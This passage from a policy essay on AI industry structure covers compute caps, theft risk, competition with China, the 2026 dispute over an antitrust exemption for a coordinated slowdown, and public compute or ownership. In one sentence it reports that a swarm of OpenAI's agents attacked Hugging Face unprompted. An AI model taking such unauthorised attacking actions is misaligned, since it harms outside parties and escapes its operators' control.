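The industry's behaviour gives the race model some support. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They evidently think that a company that took more care on its own would lose its position.

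### Misuse, and who pays for it

Every company with a dangerous model is another place where a thief could steal it or an employee could misuse it. Suppose each company has a 2 percent chance a year of a serious theft, independent of the others. The annual chance of at least one serious theft is then almost 10 percent with five companies and about 18 percent with ten. Smaller companies might also have less money for security.

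Minimum security standards would reduce this risk without limiting the number of developers. Five companies with a 0.4 percent risk each would together be about as safe as one company with a 2 percent risk. A cap also wouldn't require anyone to publish a model's weights. Vipra and Korinek note that open models reduce concentration but are easier for malicious people to abuse. A government could restrict their release under any market structure.

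Vipra and Korinek also point out that a dominant company may take safety more seriously because it bears more of the harm it causes. Suppose an accident would cost the whole industry $10 billion in lost business, and a $5 billion precaution would prevent it. A company with 90 percent of the market would lose $9 billion in the accident, so it would pay for the precaution, while a company with 20 percent would lose only $2 billion and have no financial reason to do so.

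This works only for losses that fall on the industry. If the accident also did $500 billion of damage to the public, neither company would take most of that damage into account unless the law made it pay, and the bill could exceed what either company was worth. Regulation or compulsory insurance would give both companies a reason to prevent the accident without requiring the government to accept a monopoly.

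### China, scale and the power of the state

Critics object that an American cap would help China. The strength of this objection depends on how high the cap is. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or those they rented abroad. Under a 10 percent cap, one American company could still have had almost twice as much as all of them combined, but under a 3 percent cap, a Chinese government that pooled its companies' chips would have had more than any American developer.

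A cap would not reduce America's total supply of AI chips if other American companies bought the chips that the largest companies could not. But if American investment fell, China's share would rise, and closer Chinese competition would push American developers to take less care. Any American cap should therefore be well above what China could devote to one project, and Congress would need to revisit it as China's share changed. Export controls would affect that share more directly than a domestic cap.

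A cap would also sacrifice economies of scale. Vipra and Korinek argue that one company can produce several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can. If five companies each spend $5 billion training similar models, they spend $20 billion more than one company would. Some of that extra money is wasted, but some pays for different ideas, which the rise in patenting after AT&T's breakup suggests can be valuable. People who want AI to advance more slowly may not see the lost scale as a drawback.

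The concern about state power is harder to answer. An official who could grant waivers, define "control" or decide which chips counted could favour companies that helped the government. Davidson and colleagues include heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, so a cap could weaken one potential plotter while strengthening another. Congress could reduce the risk by setting the percentage in the statute, allowing few exceptions and requiring the agency to publish each one. Some risk would remain because somebody would still have to enforce the law.

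### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

If competition makes developers careless, they could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. This conflict became a public dispute in 2026.

In July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the government for tools to slow AI if necessary. That month, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill that would give developers a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

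Amodei's September essay went further. It cited the acceleration of AI research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. Amodei proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators that access. Amodei wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" for the companies to coordinate.

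The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, September 12. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would match the commitment on evaluators and did not think it needed to wait for an exemption (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). An American exemption would not have protected the companies in Europe, where, Constantin noted, they had nobody to ask for one.

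The companies may have sought something broader in private, since the exemption that Law360 described would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes much further than discussing safety. Companies can warn one another about a dangerous flaw without agreeing on when to release their next models.

The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the leading companies to protect their position. President Trump used social media to reject the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". However, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supported steps similar to the outside evaluators Amodei wanted.

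On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require reduces the value of what customers pay for. Huamani reported that they object to companies substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption, or to any company slowing down by itself.

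The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies reached an agreement. Three executives endorsed a competitor's essay on the day it appeared, which is suggestive, but companies can say similar things in public without having agreed to. The lawsuit could still discourage useful safety talks, since any meeting between the companies might become evidence.

Critics had good reason to be suspicious of the companies. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei had promised that pacing could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." If every developer slowed equally, the leaders would stay ahead, and a newcomer bound by the same limits would take longer to catch up.

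In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) of the Open Markets Institute called the request for an exemption "a ruse". They did not object to companies discussing safety, and they proposed a structure for those talks that could serve until Washington had what they consider real leadership.

Antitrust experts mostly took a similar position in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Nearly all opposed an exemption written by Congress, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggestion was a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

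A letter might cover shared tests or warnings about a flaw, but a slowdown would be harder to approve. Another expert thought a 1978 Supreme Court ruling probably stopped the agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. In that case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court refused to consider the argument.

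Legislation would avoid most of the legal problem, because companies that obey a limit set by law have not made a private agreement. In November Amodei proposed a law with risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself and broader limits on the pace of development. Congress would have to avoid simply adopting the limits that suited the leading companies.

Capping each company's compute can make it harder to slow all of them down. A cap keeps several developers in competition, which gives each a reason to hurry, and having more developers makes any voluntary agreement harder to reach and check. A government that adopted a cap for safety would therefore probably also need to set minimum precautions itself.

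### Public computing power and public ownership

A government could leave the largest companies alone and provide computing power to everyone else. The United States began a small pilot of a shared research resource in 2024. In 2025, the European Commission planned up to five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip matched an H100, the five sites together would have had 2.5 percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025.

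Matching the leading developers would cost far more. At $20,000 per H100-equivalent, chips equal to 5 percent of the world's compute in mid-2026 would have cost about $44 billion. The world total has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so the government would have to more than triple its stock every year to keep that share.

Public computing power would help universities and small companies without forcing anyone to sell anything. It would also let independent researchers test powerful models, which could improve safety. But it would not stop the largest company from growing. If it helped more developers build dangerous models, it would add to the risk of misuse, so the government would have to attach security conditions. Officials would also decide who got the chips, which would give them some of the power they would have if they ran a cap.

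Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for 50 percent public ownership would change who profits from AI companies, and perhaps who controls them, without making any of them smaller. Public ownership could calm a race between companies, because an owner with half of every leading developer would profit whichever finished first and so have less reason to let any of them take risks to win. For the same reason, the owner would care less about whether they competed, as was true of Rockefeller after the breakup of Standard Oil.

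If the public's shares carried votes, the government could block a reckless release without going to court. But one administration would then have influence over every leading developer, which would leave little protection against a head of state who wanted to misuse AI. Non-voting shares in an independent fund would avoid that danger. They would give the public half of the profits but no say in how the companies built AI.
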